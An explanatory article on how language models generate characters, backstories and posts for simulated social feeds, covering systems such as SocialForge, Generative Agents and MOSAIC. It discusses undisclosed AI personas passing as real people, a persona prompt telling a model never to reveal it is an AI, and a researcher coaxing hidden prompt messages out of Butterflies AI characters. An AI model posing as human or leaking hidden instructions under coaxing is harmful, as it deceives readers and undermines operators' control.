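# AI-generated characters and social media posts in simulated fictional worlds

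## What a simulated social feed is and how its characters can be presented

A simulated social feed is a social media timeline in which a language model, a program that generates text, creates most or all of the accounts and posts. As on an ordinary social network, accounts have names, pictures and followers, and a person who joins can post, reply and like.

In an invented example, a simulated feed is set in a harbour town called Pellow Quay. A user signs up and finds a timeline already showing ferry times and posts about a council meeting. She posts one line, asking where a newcomer can get decent bread. Within seconds Bridie Tonkin, a 61-year-old baker according to her profile, replies that there has been none since the flood washed her shop out to sea three winters ago. Len Oates, her former business partner, adds that half of the ovens were his and that he is still waiting for the money.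 A ferry pilot tells them to argue elsewhere, and apparently told them the same thing last week. One piece of software wrote everything except the user's post, running several times with different instructions. The game Status puts its players on a feed of this general kind, often among characters from films and comics, as one player recounts in the blog post *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology*.

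### How a text predictor can write as a baker

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers have trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Anthropic's *Glossary*, from the company that makes the Claude models, puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution:

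P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To produce each of Bridie Tonkin's posts, the surrounding software repeatedly draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The prompt is the text that the model starts from, and users usually see only a little of it. Developers write a hidden opening that sets the scene and describes a character, sometimes with a few lines of sample dialogue, and the software adds whatever the user typed. For the reply about bread, the prompt might contain a description of Bridie, the last dozen posts in the thread, and an instruction to keep the reply short.

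The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training text, which the model cannot look up. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists a limit of a million tokens for the company's newest models. At 3.5 characters a token, that is about 25,000 posts of 140 characters. A busy feed will exceed this limit, and Anthropic warns that recall gets worse as the window fills, so developers have to choose what to include. Anything they leave out can't affect the reply unless the model knows it from training.

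Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model needs to represent characters in order to predict text well. To continue an argument on a web forum, it needs some representation of what each person wants and how each one writes. They give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on David's ambition and on Linda's ignorance of it. In this respect the model is a little like an author, and it can draw on the many novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text. If a prompt describes a sixty-one-year-old baker with a grievance, the model is likely to continue with the sort of thing such a person would post.

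On this view, the helpful assistant that most people know from chatbots is also a character, which developers have refined by further training. A prompt that casts the model as Bridie has it play her instead of the assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but the basic idea is enough for fictional feeds.

The comparison with an author fails in one respect, because a model doesn't decide unstated facts in advance. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. The model generates answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, Bridie has no particular number of sisters until some text specifies one, and she may tell one user that she has two sisters and another, in a separate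 thread, that she has none. People who build feeds therefore write down such details about their characters.

### Persona, profile, backstory and world state

A persona is the set of traits, facts and manner of speaking that someone instructs a model to adopt. The word has looser uses. Marks and colleagues apply it to any character a model has learned to simulate, whether or not anyone asked for it, and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) defines personas as digital representations of individuals, with demographic, psychological and behavioural attributes. For a feed, the instruction is what matters, because it is what separates one account from the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, a system that replays published stories with model-played characters, express this in a formula:

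π_M(a | c, h)

Here M is the model, c is the persona, h is the story so far, and π_M gives the probability of each action a. Every main character shares the same M. If Bridie and Len run on one model, they differ only in what the software puts into c and h.

A persona can be very short. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated a game town with 25 characters and started each from a single paragraph about identity, occupation and relationships. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which runs a simulated network, uses a persona prompt of a few lines. It casts the model as Alex_0, a 34-year-old nurse who is curious, disagreeable and about average in everything else. Posts can be up to 60 words, and Alex_0 must never mention being an AI. The software then shows the model a feed and has it choose one action: post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or pass.

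A character profile is the written record of a persona. On a feed, some of it is public (the name, picture and line of biography) and the rest stays in the prompt. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a fuller profile than most, with entries for appearance, temperament, skills, habitual phrases, social setting, personal history and relationships with the other characters present. Grudges belong under relationships, and Len's claim to half the ovens has to appear in both his profile and Bridie's so that she can understand what he is talking about.

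A backstory is the invented life history that explains a character's traits and opinions. Bridie's flood, for example, explains her feelings about the council. *Mikasa* (2026), a companion chatbot, takes its backstory from an existing fictional character and turns it into constraints in the prompt. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) instead fits the backstory to the user. Its program first asks what is troubling them and then generates a character who once had a similar trouble and got over it.

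In-world content is everything that exists inside the fiction, including posts, replies, news items and private messages. A character's profile is normally created before their content. *SentinelBench* (2026), a set of mock applications for testing software agents, generated 100 fictitious people, then used each person's profile in the prompt to generate their emails, posts and playlists.

World state is the stored set of facts about the fiction that each new item should be consistent with. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes it as who is where, what has just happened and what is currently true. In the paper's game engine, it consists of structured files, and one file might record a town's gates and its law on carrying weapons. When a player walks into a tavern, the model proposes a change to the player's recorded position, and ordinary software checks that the rules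 allow the change before saving it.

One of the ANIMASK stories, about a town that pumped its lake dry, clearly shows the difference between a persona and the world. Intermittent taps and private water supplies in the rich districts belong to the world state. The persona of Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, includes her goal of getting the supply back and what she privately knows about a woman whose touch brings water. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the world further, into global facts such as institutions and local facts about each place. Its system revises these and the characters' own records as the story runs. In Pellow Quay, the council's refusal to pay would be a global fact and the boarded-up shopfront a local one. If the council pays Bridie on Tuesday, the record has to be updated, or on Wednesday she will still complain that she hasn't been paid.

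### What the feeds are for

Some simulated social feeds are games. In Status, players choose who they will be and who their first follower is, according to its founder, interviewed in *That's the beauty of the LLM*. Other feeds grow out of companion apps. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Character.AI as a platform for making and sharing custom characters, and ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’* reports that the platform has added a scrolling feed on which those characters post.

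Simulated feeds are also used for training. In *SocialForge*, Oliveri, Gadek and colleagues (2025) fill a mock social network built around a fictional country so that trainees can practise spotting influence campaigns. Hicks, Farag and Carley (2026) generate collections of messages in the format of X for similar teaching in *Synthetic social media creation for social-cybersecurity training*. Social scientists study group behaviour by letting model-driven accounts post, repost and follow one another on synthetic platforms. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) calls this method generative social simulation.

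### Open fiction, labelled personas and undisclosed personas

Generated characters can be presented as open fiction, as labelled personas or as undisclosed personas. In open fiction, users know that the characters are invented and generated. TechRadar's *SocialAI makes you the most important* describes a clear example, an app called SocialAI on which each user meets only chatbots. The developer writes in the App Store listing that "All 'followers' are simulated fictional characters." A labelled persona is a generated character placed among real accounts with a notice that it is AI. An undisclosed persona is a generated character presented as a real person, with no notice. Disclosure means any label, notice or reminder that tells people a persona or its content is AI-generated.

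Suppose Bridie's public profile and latest post read as follows:

> **Bridie Tonkin, 61,** is a baker who lost her shop in the flood three winters back. She's still waiting on the council.
>
> That's forty-one letters now. My mother's ovens are at the bottom of the harbour and they've sent me another form.

On the Pellow Quay feed, which is openly fictional, this post is part of a game. The player knows that there was no flood and there are no ovens. She can take Bridie's side, provoke Len, or run for the council herself. Everything in the post is false, but it doesn't mislead her, just as a line in a play doesn't mislead the audience.

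Suppose a company puts the same account on an ordinary social network, among real bakers and councils, with a small badge that marks it as an AI character. Readers who notice the badge know that Bridie doesn't exist, but they don't know whether anything she posts is about the real world. Floods do happen, and councils do delay claims. A charity may have based Bridie on true cases, or somebody may want the council voted out. A man who replies that the same thing happened to his father can't tell whether he has joined a story, a campaign or an advertisement.

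Without the badge marking the character as fictional, the post becomes a lie. Readers will take it as a real woman's account of losing her livelihood, and may write to a councillor or send twenty pounds because of it. Whoever set up the account is responsible for the lie. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, so it can't deliberately deceive anyone, though theories of make-believe and deception leave room for dispute about where pretending stops.

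The text is the same in all these cases, and the prompt can be too. Telling Alex_0 never to mention being an AI is harmless in a simulation where the only readers are other model-driven accounts, but on a live network it would be an instruction to pass as human. The presentation depends on what surrounds the text, so a screenshot of Bridie's post can circulate outside the game without any sign of where it came from. Training exercises are slightly more complicated because trainees know that the whole network is invented but must work out which of its accounts are fake within the story.

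### What different kinds of evidence can show

A description of a system can establish that it was built and how it works, but not that anyone enjoys it or believes in its characters. Huang and colleagues list 15 incidents from their own engine's play history, but note that the list is no substitute for the player study they have planned.

Benchmark tests compare models on fixed tasks, such as answering questions about a character's past. Another model often marks the answers, and a character that scores well may still bore or fail to convince a human reader. Text comparisons measure how far generated posts differ from real ones in features such as vocabulary or length, but they are weak evidence about behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) makes this criticism of simulated platforms. Researchers usually build these platforms to test how algorithms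 affect social life, then validate them by checking whether the posts superficially resemble real ones.

Someone who uses an app for a few weeks can report what it is like to use, but their experience may not be typical, and they see little of how the app works. In *thinking about thailand*, a researcher coaxed characters on Butterflies AI, a network of AI-generated accounts, into repeating four hidden messages that come before every private chat. The researcher could not find out who had chosen those messages or why.

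Randomized experiments are the best way to find out whether a label or a persona changes what people believe or do. The results hold for the participants, task and model tested, and models quickly become outdated. Case reports prove that something has happened outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a persona that nobody detects is never reported. Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as deceiving someone, but it cannot measure how many people are deceived. The text of a law sets out what a company must disclose. Finding out whether the company complies, and whether users notice the disclosure, requires separate research.

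## How a cast, its backstories and its posts are generated

Almost all published accounts of how to build a simulated feed come from people who have built one, and they describe their prompts and databases in detail and usually compare their output with a simpler method's. SocialForge, a training system that fills a mock social network built around a fictional country, is a good place to start because Oliveri and colleagues printed examples from every stage, including some failures.

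### From a scenario to 2,250 posts

An exercise begins with a scenario, a structured document in which the trainers list factions (groups with shared aims), narratives (a topic plus a stance on it) and events. In the example scenario, Verdantia is a neutral country whose government faces both rioters and a pro-Western intelligentsia. Two outside powers, the West and Louraly, compete for Verdantia's allegiance. The sixth faction, Tabiscus, takes in refugees from the riots, and Louraly attacks it for doing so.

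The scenario has 6 factions, 8 narratives and 9 events. That isn't much material for thousands of posts, so SocialForge has a language model expand the scenario before any account posts. The examples below all come from Tabiscus's side of the argument.

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factions | 6 | Tabiscus |
| Narratives | 8 | Tabiscus is right to welcome refugees |
| Events | 9 | Tabiscus announces that it will take refugees from Verdantia |
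| Subnarratives | 75 | Refugees need schooling and jobs in order to integrate |
| Events and sub-events in use | 47 | Tabiscan intelligence arrests a Louraly spy ring after a night raid |
| Population segments | 15 | Centre-right, white-collar Christian women aged 30 to 50 |
| Individuals with accounts | 371 | MarieDupont337b |
| Posts per dataset | 2,250 | A post about refugees and the arrests |

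The model wrote five sub-events, or possible developments, for each of the nine events. Software then compared the meaning of every event and sub-event with that of every subnarrative and linked the ones that were similar enough. In the end, 47 of the 54 events and sub-events were used.

The population segments also come from the narratives, since a real influence campaign aims each message at people likely to accept it. SocialForge turns the segments into individuals by adding scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each individual gets an account and some ordinary interests, such as football or computer science, so that partisans can post about other things too.

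Finally, a smaller model receives one account, its subnarrative and the linked events, and writes a post. It does this 30 times for each of the 75 subnarratives. The planning material is in English and the posts are in French. In her post, Marie supports the refugees, calls the arrest of the spies a victory for public safety, and asks for education and jobs. The arrest comes from the sub-event and the rest from the subnarrative.

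### Why a bare scenario gives repetitive posts

The simpler method is to put the scenario in a prompt and ask for a post 2,250 times. Identical prompts give identical probabilities for the first word, so all the variety has to come from the random draw. SocialForge's settings for posts limit that draw to the 15 most probable tokens and use a moderate temperature (the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens), which tilts it further towards the most probable of them. A slightly more probable opening can therefore begin a great many posts. This would spoil an exercise, because trainees could find the generated accounts by their shared phrases without studying their behaviour.

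Raising the temperature adds only a little variety to a model's answers. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had models complete a personality questionnaire thousands of times without any persona. At temperature 0 every completed questionnaire was the same. At temperature 1 the answers varied slightly, but their range was still far narrower than that of human answers. For one model, a measure of the mismatch with human answers fell from 1.43 to 1.09 as the temperature rose. Giving the same model personas written by GPT-4o lowered it to 0.58.

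SocialForge's finer constraints also work by changing the prompt each time. A prompt for a Tabiscan office worker's post about schools for refugees makes different openings likely than a prompt for a rioter's post about a smashed shopfront.

Oliveri and colleagues generated five datasets with SocialForge and, as a baseline, five from the bare scenario. Their homogenization score, the average similarity in meaning between pairs of posts, was 0.535 for SocialForge against 0.569 for the baseline. The compression ratio, which measures how far a standard program can shrink the text and is higher for repetitive text, was 4.02 against 4.96. SocialForge reduced repeated wording by about a fifth but repeated meaning by only 6%. The gap in similarity between the two methods was larger among posts about the same event (0.599 against 0.699), which matters because people often read such posts together.

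These gains are useful but modest. The baseline had no personas, subnarratives or sub-events, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The sub-events may have contributed more than the personas. SocialForge fills in its individuals from a template, and their descriptions were very similar, with a homogenization score of 0.834, compared with 0.552 for the sub-events.

Personality scores also have no effect unless the model acts on them. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* converts each score into one of nine descriptions, from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and gives every candidate model a 120-item personality questionnaire before using it. The study excluded one model that ranked nine combinations of traits almost perfectly by agreeableness but separated its most and least agreeable characters by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Those characters behaved much the same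 in the simulation.

Casts with more varied personalities kept a wider range of opinions than uniform ones, which tended to drift into agreement. In one run with 100 highly agreeable characters, 98 ended up on the same side of a question about gun control.

### Posts that argue for the wrong side

Fifteen people rated samples of SocialForge's output. In a sample of 90 posts, the assigned constraints appeared in 86%, and 69% followed them correctly. The other posts in which the constraints appeared mentioned the right subject but mishandled it, for example by taking the wrong stance. The 69% figure is less reliable because the raters agreed only 50% of the time on whether a post had followed its constraints, compared with 75% on whether the constraints appeared.

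Mistakes can occur well before any posts are generated. One narrative in the scenario opposes Louraly's economic independence and promotes globalization. From this, the model derived a subnarrative in favour of self-sufficiency and local production, which is the other side's position. At 30 posts per subnarrative, that mistake would put 30 posts on the wrong side. Checking 75 subnarratives takes much less work than checking 2,250 posts, and a larger model can do some of it. The larger model gave this subnarrative the lowest possible mark, and its marks in general correlated with the human raters' marks at 0.78.

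The same larger model also rated how realistic the posts were on a scale of 1 to 7. SocialForge scored 4.81 against the baseline's 4.67 on randomly mixed posts, and 4.65 against 4.45 on posts grouped by keyword. These differences are small compared with the typical spread of about one point, and the model never gave a 1 or a 7. A more important limitation is that nobody compared its realism ratings with human ones, so Oliveri and colleagues treat them only as an indication. Direct comparisons with real posts are needed to determine whether generated posts resemble them. SocialForge has been used in real training sessions, and its developers report that users were very satisfied, but they give no figures.

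A system that generates hundreds of partisan characters on demand could also supply a real influence campaign. Oliveri and colleagues run their system on an isolated network so that posts can't leak out, using models that don't need an internet connection. Every country and person in the exercise is fictional, which reduces the risk of defamation, and all participants know that AI generated the content. The developers have released a dataset but don't plan to release the system without controls. These measures protect trainees and bystanders but do little to stop someone from rebuilding the system from the published description.

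### How a character keeps a past

SocialForge writes a post from an account's profile, subnarrative and events, without a record of the account's earlier posts. That may be enough for a short exercise, but a player who talks to Bridie every evening will expect her to remember yesterday. The usual solution comes from *Generative Agents*, in which Park and colleagues gave each of 25 townspeople a "memory stream", a running list in plain sentences of what the character has done and noticed. Each entry includes the time it was made and the time the software last used it.

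The list of a character's memories quickly becomes too long for a prompt. Park and colleagues found that summarizing it produced bland characters. When they asked Isabella, a café worker, what she was passionate about, she talked about collaboration and cleanliness if the prompt contained a summary. When it contained a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

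The software chooses memories by giving each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves roughly every six days. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is stored. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out an 8. Relevance is how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing.

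The software then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three with equal weight to score each memory. It puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until no more fit.

Suppose Len has just posted again that half the ovens were his. Bridie has three memories, but her prompt has room for only two. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell shows a raw value followed by its rescaled value.

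| Bridie's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She complained about a late ferry (last retrieved 2 hours ago) | 0.99 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |
| The flood took her shop (100 hours ago) | 0.61 → 0.55 | 10 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.57 | 2.12 |
| Len paid for two of the four ovens (400 hours ago) | 0.13 → 0 | 7 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 1 | 1.63 |

The flood and Len's payment go into the prompt, and the ferry stays out even though it is the most recent. If recency were the only criterion, Bridie might answer a man who wants his money back with a remark about the ferry. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so the flood and the payment will both have a recency close to 1 next time. A grievance that a character keeps mentioning stays easy to retrieve. This suits Bridie, but it could make a character keep returning to one subject.

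Retrieval finds separate facts, but some questions require a conclusion drawn from them. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using only his raw observations, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew. They addressed this with a process called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the software gives the model the character's 100 latest memories and prompts it for three questions that could be answered from them. The software then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions, citing the memories that support them. The software adds the conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. After reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.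 From a dozen of Bridie's posts about council forms, the model might conclude that she no longer expects to be paid.

The stream also contains plans. Without them, Klaus ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because eating lunch was reasonable at each of those times. A shop on a simulated feed could likewise announce its grand opening every morning without a plan.

To test the scheme, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank the characters' interview answers by believability, then converted the rankings into ratings similar to those used in chess. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 with no memory at all. Crowdworkers who answered in character scored 23.0, which was not significantly better than the version without memory. The crowdworkers were a check on basic competence, so the result doesn't mean that the system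 writes better than a novelist. The ratings are good evidence that each layer of memory helps, at least after two game days with a 2023 model. Tests over longer periods are needed to detect persona drift, the gradual loss of a character's assigned traits.

The characters sometimes made mistakes because a relevant memory never reached the prompt. Tom remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the Valentine's Day party, but he wasn't sure there was going to be a party. Characters also added details that weren't in their memories. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two of them had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the model's training text covered the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. A more capable model will have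 even more information about the economist, so it seems wise to avoid famous names in a fictional town.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scoring scheme, although the original set all the weights to 1. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also gives its characters importance scores and a weighted retrieval rule.

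### What goes into the prompt for one post

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, a simulated social network for studying misinformation, print the whole prompt with which a character writes a post. It contains the character's background, relevant memories, the character's own recent posts, and recent posts from the feed. A prompt on this pattern for Bridie might read:

> Background: Bridie Tonkin, 61, is a baker who lost her shop in the flood three winters ago.
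>
> Memories: Len Oates paid for two of the four ovens. The council has returned the claim form twice.
>
> Your recent posts: That's forty-one letters now.
>
> Your feed: The ferry pilot has cancelled the 7.40. Len Oates is asking for his money again.
>
> Write a short post in character. Choose a subject that your recent posts don't cover, and don't always begin the same way.

Without the background, Bridie and the ferry pilot would sound alike. The memories stop her from treating Len as a stranger. Her recent posts help the model avoid repeating her complaints about letters, and the feed lets her join the rest of the town in discussing the ferry. These are reasons for the design, not measured effects, since MOSAIC's experiments are about fact-checking and the spread of news.

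The instructions at the end of the real prompt suggest what tends to go wrong. They ask the model to vary its subjects, not to use emojis every time, and not to start post after post with a word such as "just". The list of the model's own recent posts could encourage some of the repetition it is supposed to prevent. Horenbergerb (2024), a hobbyist builder of fictional worlds, points out in *Structured world generation with LLMs* that phrases already in the context become more likely to appear again.

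MOSAIC's memory is cruder than that of *Generative Agents*. A memory starts with an importance of 0.5 and gains 0.1 for each keyword it contains, such as "hate", "failed" or "friend", up to a maximum of 1. The software multiplies this by a decay factor that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a day, and ignores any memory that scores below 0.3. Unless something retrieves it in the meantime, a memory without keywords drops out after four days and even the most important one after seven. Bridie's memory of the flood would be gone within a week if the flood weren't also in her background. Scoring memories this way requires no extra language model computation, but the score doesn't depend on what the current thread is about.

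Which posts appear in a character's feed also matters. By default, MOSAIC shows up to 15 posts from accounts the character follows and 10 from others. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* shows no more than 10 posts, ranked by likes, age and how close the author's opinion is to the character's, with a bonus for accounts the character follows. Under that rule, Bridie might see very few of Len's posts, which would be worse for the player.

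### Invented backstories and borrowed ones

MOSAIC can generate a character from the answers to 23 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, education, hobbies and politics. The software draws the answers at random but keeps them somewhat plausible. For instance, ages cluster around 35, and a character's first language depends on ethnicity. A template or a language model then turns the answers into a paragraph of backstory. MOSAIC can also build characters from the answers of 204 people who were paid to take a survey for this purpose.

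Other systems use people's existing posts. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) built *SYNTHIA* from posts on Bluesky, a social network with openly available data. They selected users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, left out replies and reposts, removed names and links, and had a model write a first-person life story from what remained. They then compared these stories with Anthology, an earlier collection that a model had made up without source material.

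A model acting as judge found at least one internal contradiction in 63% of the invented stories and in 18% of those based on posts. In one invented story, the narrator believes that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out at about the same time, when they are thirty years apart. The example from SYNTHIA, in which a man from a wealthy family wants to help his immigrant parents with their living expenses, is less convincing because the family could have lost its money. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, and different models had written the two collections, so the exact figures are doubtful. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that basing a story on a real person's posts would make it more consistent.

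Borrowed backstories still contain a lot of invention. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split 250 of them into individual claims and checked each one against the original posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had fewer than 20 posts to work from, and 75% when it had more than 200.

Hu and colleagues were more concerned with the cast as a whole. They collected more than 160,000 personas from the authors of Reddit posts, tweets and blogs, and had a model answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. They then compared the answers with those of a million real people by calculating a weight for each persona:

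weight = density of human answers ÷ density of persona answers

For example, if a certain pattern of answers occurred in 6% of people and 2% of personas, personas with that pattern would have a weight of 3. The software keeps the 70% of personas with the highest weights. It then uses a method called optimal transport to match these personas with human answers at the lowest total mismatch, and calculates from the matches how often to pick each persona.

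For one model, the resulting cast of 5,000 had a mismatch of 0.16 with the human answers, compared with 0.22 for a random selection from the same pool and 0.25 for personas written by GPT-4o. The cast's mismatch was lower partly because Hu and colleagues selected it with the same questionnaire. On three other questionnaires, selection reduced the average mismatch only from 0.239 to 0.226, while the best existing persona collection scored 0.337. Most of the advantage on new questions therefore seems to come from starting with real people's writing.

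The drawback is that those people are still partly recognizable. Hu and colleagues print several of the personas they took from posts. One includes a young woman's small Canadian town, exercise routine and early shifts. Another gives a husband's age (25), the couple's joint income to within $15,000 and his plan to buy a house. When the system adapts him for a simulation of Germany, it moves him to Munich but keeps his age, marriage and savings plan, and gives him a similar income in euros.

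Rahimzadeh and colleagues took more precautions. They excluded deleted and protected accounts, removed names and addresses, replaced account identifiers, obscured the times of posts and restricted the data to research. Yet a program given only the finished backstories could tell whether one person followed another 72% of the time in a broad sample of the network, compared with about half the time for guessing. With excerpts of the same length from the users' own posts, accuracy was 68% or 69%. The researchers present this as a strength because the personas preserve social structure, but it also means that information about real relationships survived the removal of names.

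Bluesky's terms allow this use of public posts, but accepting them doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to become a character, particularly in a life story that is one-quarter made up. MOSAIC's survey participants had at least volunteered their answers for research. Borrowing from real people may be justified when a simulation is meant to represent a population. A game has much less need for it, because nobody expects Pellow Quay to match national averages, and its writers can check Bridie's life for contradictions before she starts posting.

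### How stored facts keep characters consistent with one another

In the examples Oliveri and colleagues print, Louraly's president is Haroun in one sub-event and Hariri in another. The original scenario event mentions only "Louraly's president", so the model seems to have made up a new name each time. One account then posts about President Hariri's speech. A careful trainee could waste time treating the mismatch as a clue.

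As with Bridie's sisters, the solution is to store the fact in the world state and copy it into every prompt that needs it. In *Generative Agents*, a server records where each character is, what they are doing and which object they are using. The places and objects form a tree, in which a stove belongs to a kitchen and the kitchen to a house. Ordinary software turns the relevant branch into a sentence, such as "there is a stove in the kitchen", and adds it to the prompt. When Isabella makes an espresso, the language model generates a description of what happens to the coffee machine, and the server changes the machine's status from "off" to "brewing coffee". Any character who then looks at the machine gets the same information.

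But characters shouldn't know everything in the record. The server sends each character only the events within its visual range, and each has a private map that goes out of date when the character leaves a place. Characters can therefore disagree because they know different things, without any inconsistency in the world. If the council pays Bridie on Tuesday and Len hasn't heard, he can still call the council a disgrace on Wednesday. News spreads as the characters talk. At the start of Park and colleagues' two-day simulation, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, eight of the 25 characters knew, and the researchers confirmed that the other seven had learned it in recorded conversations.

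On a social network, much of the world state is the network itself. MOSAIC's database records every post, comment and like, who follows whom, and which posts have appeared in each character's feed. The number of likes on a post comes from the database, so the model doesn't have to invent it. The feed history also helps to check whether a character could have known about something.

The simplest way to use stored facts is to include all of them in every request to the model. Bicking (2023) did this when making portraits for a fictional city. Each request to GPT for an image prompt included the entire world description and the character's description. Bicking's later text adventure, Intra, keeps real game state and gives characters individual perspectives (Bicking, 2025).

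*Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (Shimadzu, Utsuro and Kitayama, 2025) shows why it may be better to give characters different information. The experiment simulated two Japanese forums, one about the central bank's monetary policy and one about the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, in three versions. In the first, the characters had no access to news. In the second, they all received the same summary of three articles. In the third, each character ran its own searches, and random settings determined how widely and deeply it read.

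People who read whole threads found those with the shared summary the least natural and those with separate searches the most natural, by up to 10%. Ratings of single posts did not follow this pattern. On the Ohtani forum, posts based on the shared summary got the highest ratings for naturalness. This is probably because a post can be good on its own even if it repeats the point of several posts before it.

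The forums used real news, but the same problem could arise with invented facts. Every character in Pellow Quay needs the same date for the flood, but the minutes of the last council meeting belong only in the prompts of the two or three characters who would have read them.

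## Tests of whether characters stay consistent

A consistent character keeps its facts straight, its voice recognizable and its values steady, and it changes when the story gives it a reason to. Stored facts will stop Len Oates from getting the date of the flood wrong, but he could still sound like a customer-service agent. If Bridie is too proud to take charity, she shouldn't accept twenty pounds because a player asks nicely. But she should stop counting letters if the council pays her, and a system that freezes her personality will fail to make that change.

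### Facts, voice and values

Facts are the easiest to test because questions about them have right answers. TimeChara, a 2024 benchmark, uses questions to test whether characters know what they should at chosen points in their stories.

Characters with distinct voices can still share the same values. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, ran seventeen characters on one model with the same tools and memory, so that only the persona differed. They asked a sceptical character and an earnest one how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel. The two sounded very different, but both suggested asking whether the friend wanted feedback or validation, starting with what works, and giving specific notes. When the question was about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm conversation and offered nearly the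 same script, though the sceptic added that the user should collect evidence before going to a manager. These are case studies, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest a risk in running a whole town on one model, since Bridie and Len could sound distinct and still both propose mediation.

Brennan and Cheong recommend scoring what a character advises separately from how it sounds. To test its values, they propose putting the character under pressure, for example by flattering or contradicting it, and comparing its answer with the one it gives in a calm version of the same scene. They prefer this to personality questionnaires because models' answers to questionnaires poorly predict what the models do.

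### Changing at the right point in the story

*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether characters change when they should by asking the same question at different points in a novel. In one example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. Harry is expected to refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept later. The benchmark describes this as a shift from "punitive justice" in the first book to "empathic forgiveness" in the fifth, and links it to Sirius's death and Snape's memories. A description of Harry as simply brave and loyal gives a model no basis for changing its answer between these points.

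A character arc is a record of this kind of change. It divides the story into phases and gives each one a chapter range, a description of the character's state and the events that support that description. A language model extracts the arcs from the novel and then writes probes. Each probe has a scenario, a question and a reference answer for each phase. Some probes use a scene from the novel, some invent a new situation in the same world, and some move the character to a different setting. The full benchmark has 19 novels, 87 characters, 570 arcs and 4,854 probes.

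The main experiment used five of the novels, with 25 characters, 205 arcs and 1,754 probes. Six models answered the probes with six kinds of context, always cut off at the chapter in question. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 100 on how well the character's actions and reasoning fitted the phase and whether the answers changed in the right direction across phases. The table gives the overall scores for two of the models.

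| Context, in addition to the character's name and the chapter | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4 | 37.2 |
| The format used by TimeChara | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Summaries of the last five chapters | 57.2 | 38.7 |
| Six retrieved passages | 56.7 | 40.9 |
| The format used by LifeChoice, another earlier benchmark | 57.7 | 39.8 |
| The character arc so far | 62.4 | 43.1 |

The arc gave the best score in all six models. It beat the best alternative by 8.4 points in both models that Song and colleagues had trained on other novels in the benchmark, and by 2.2 to 4.7 points in the four off-the-shelf models.

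Adding the arc raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.5 points on scenes from the book, where retrieval can find the passage itself, but by 5.2 points in new situations within the same world and 7.7 points in situations outside it. The larger gains are the relevant ones for a social feed, because players often ask characters about things nobody has written.

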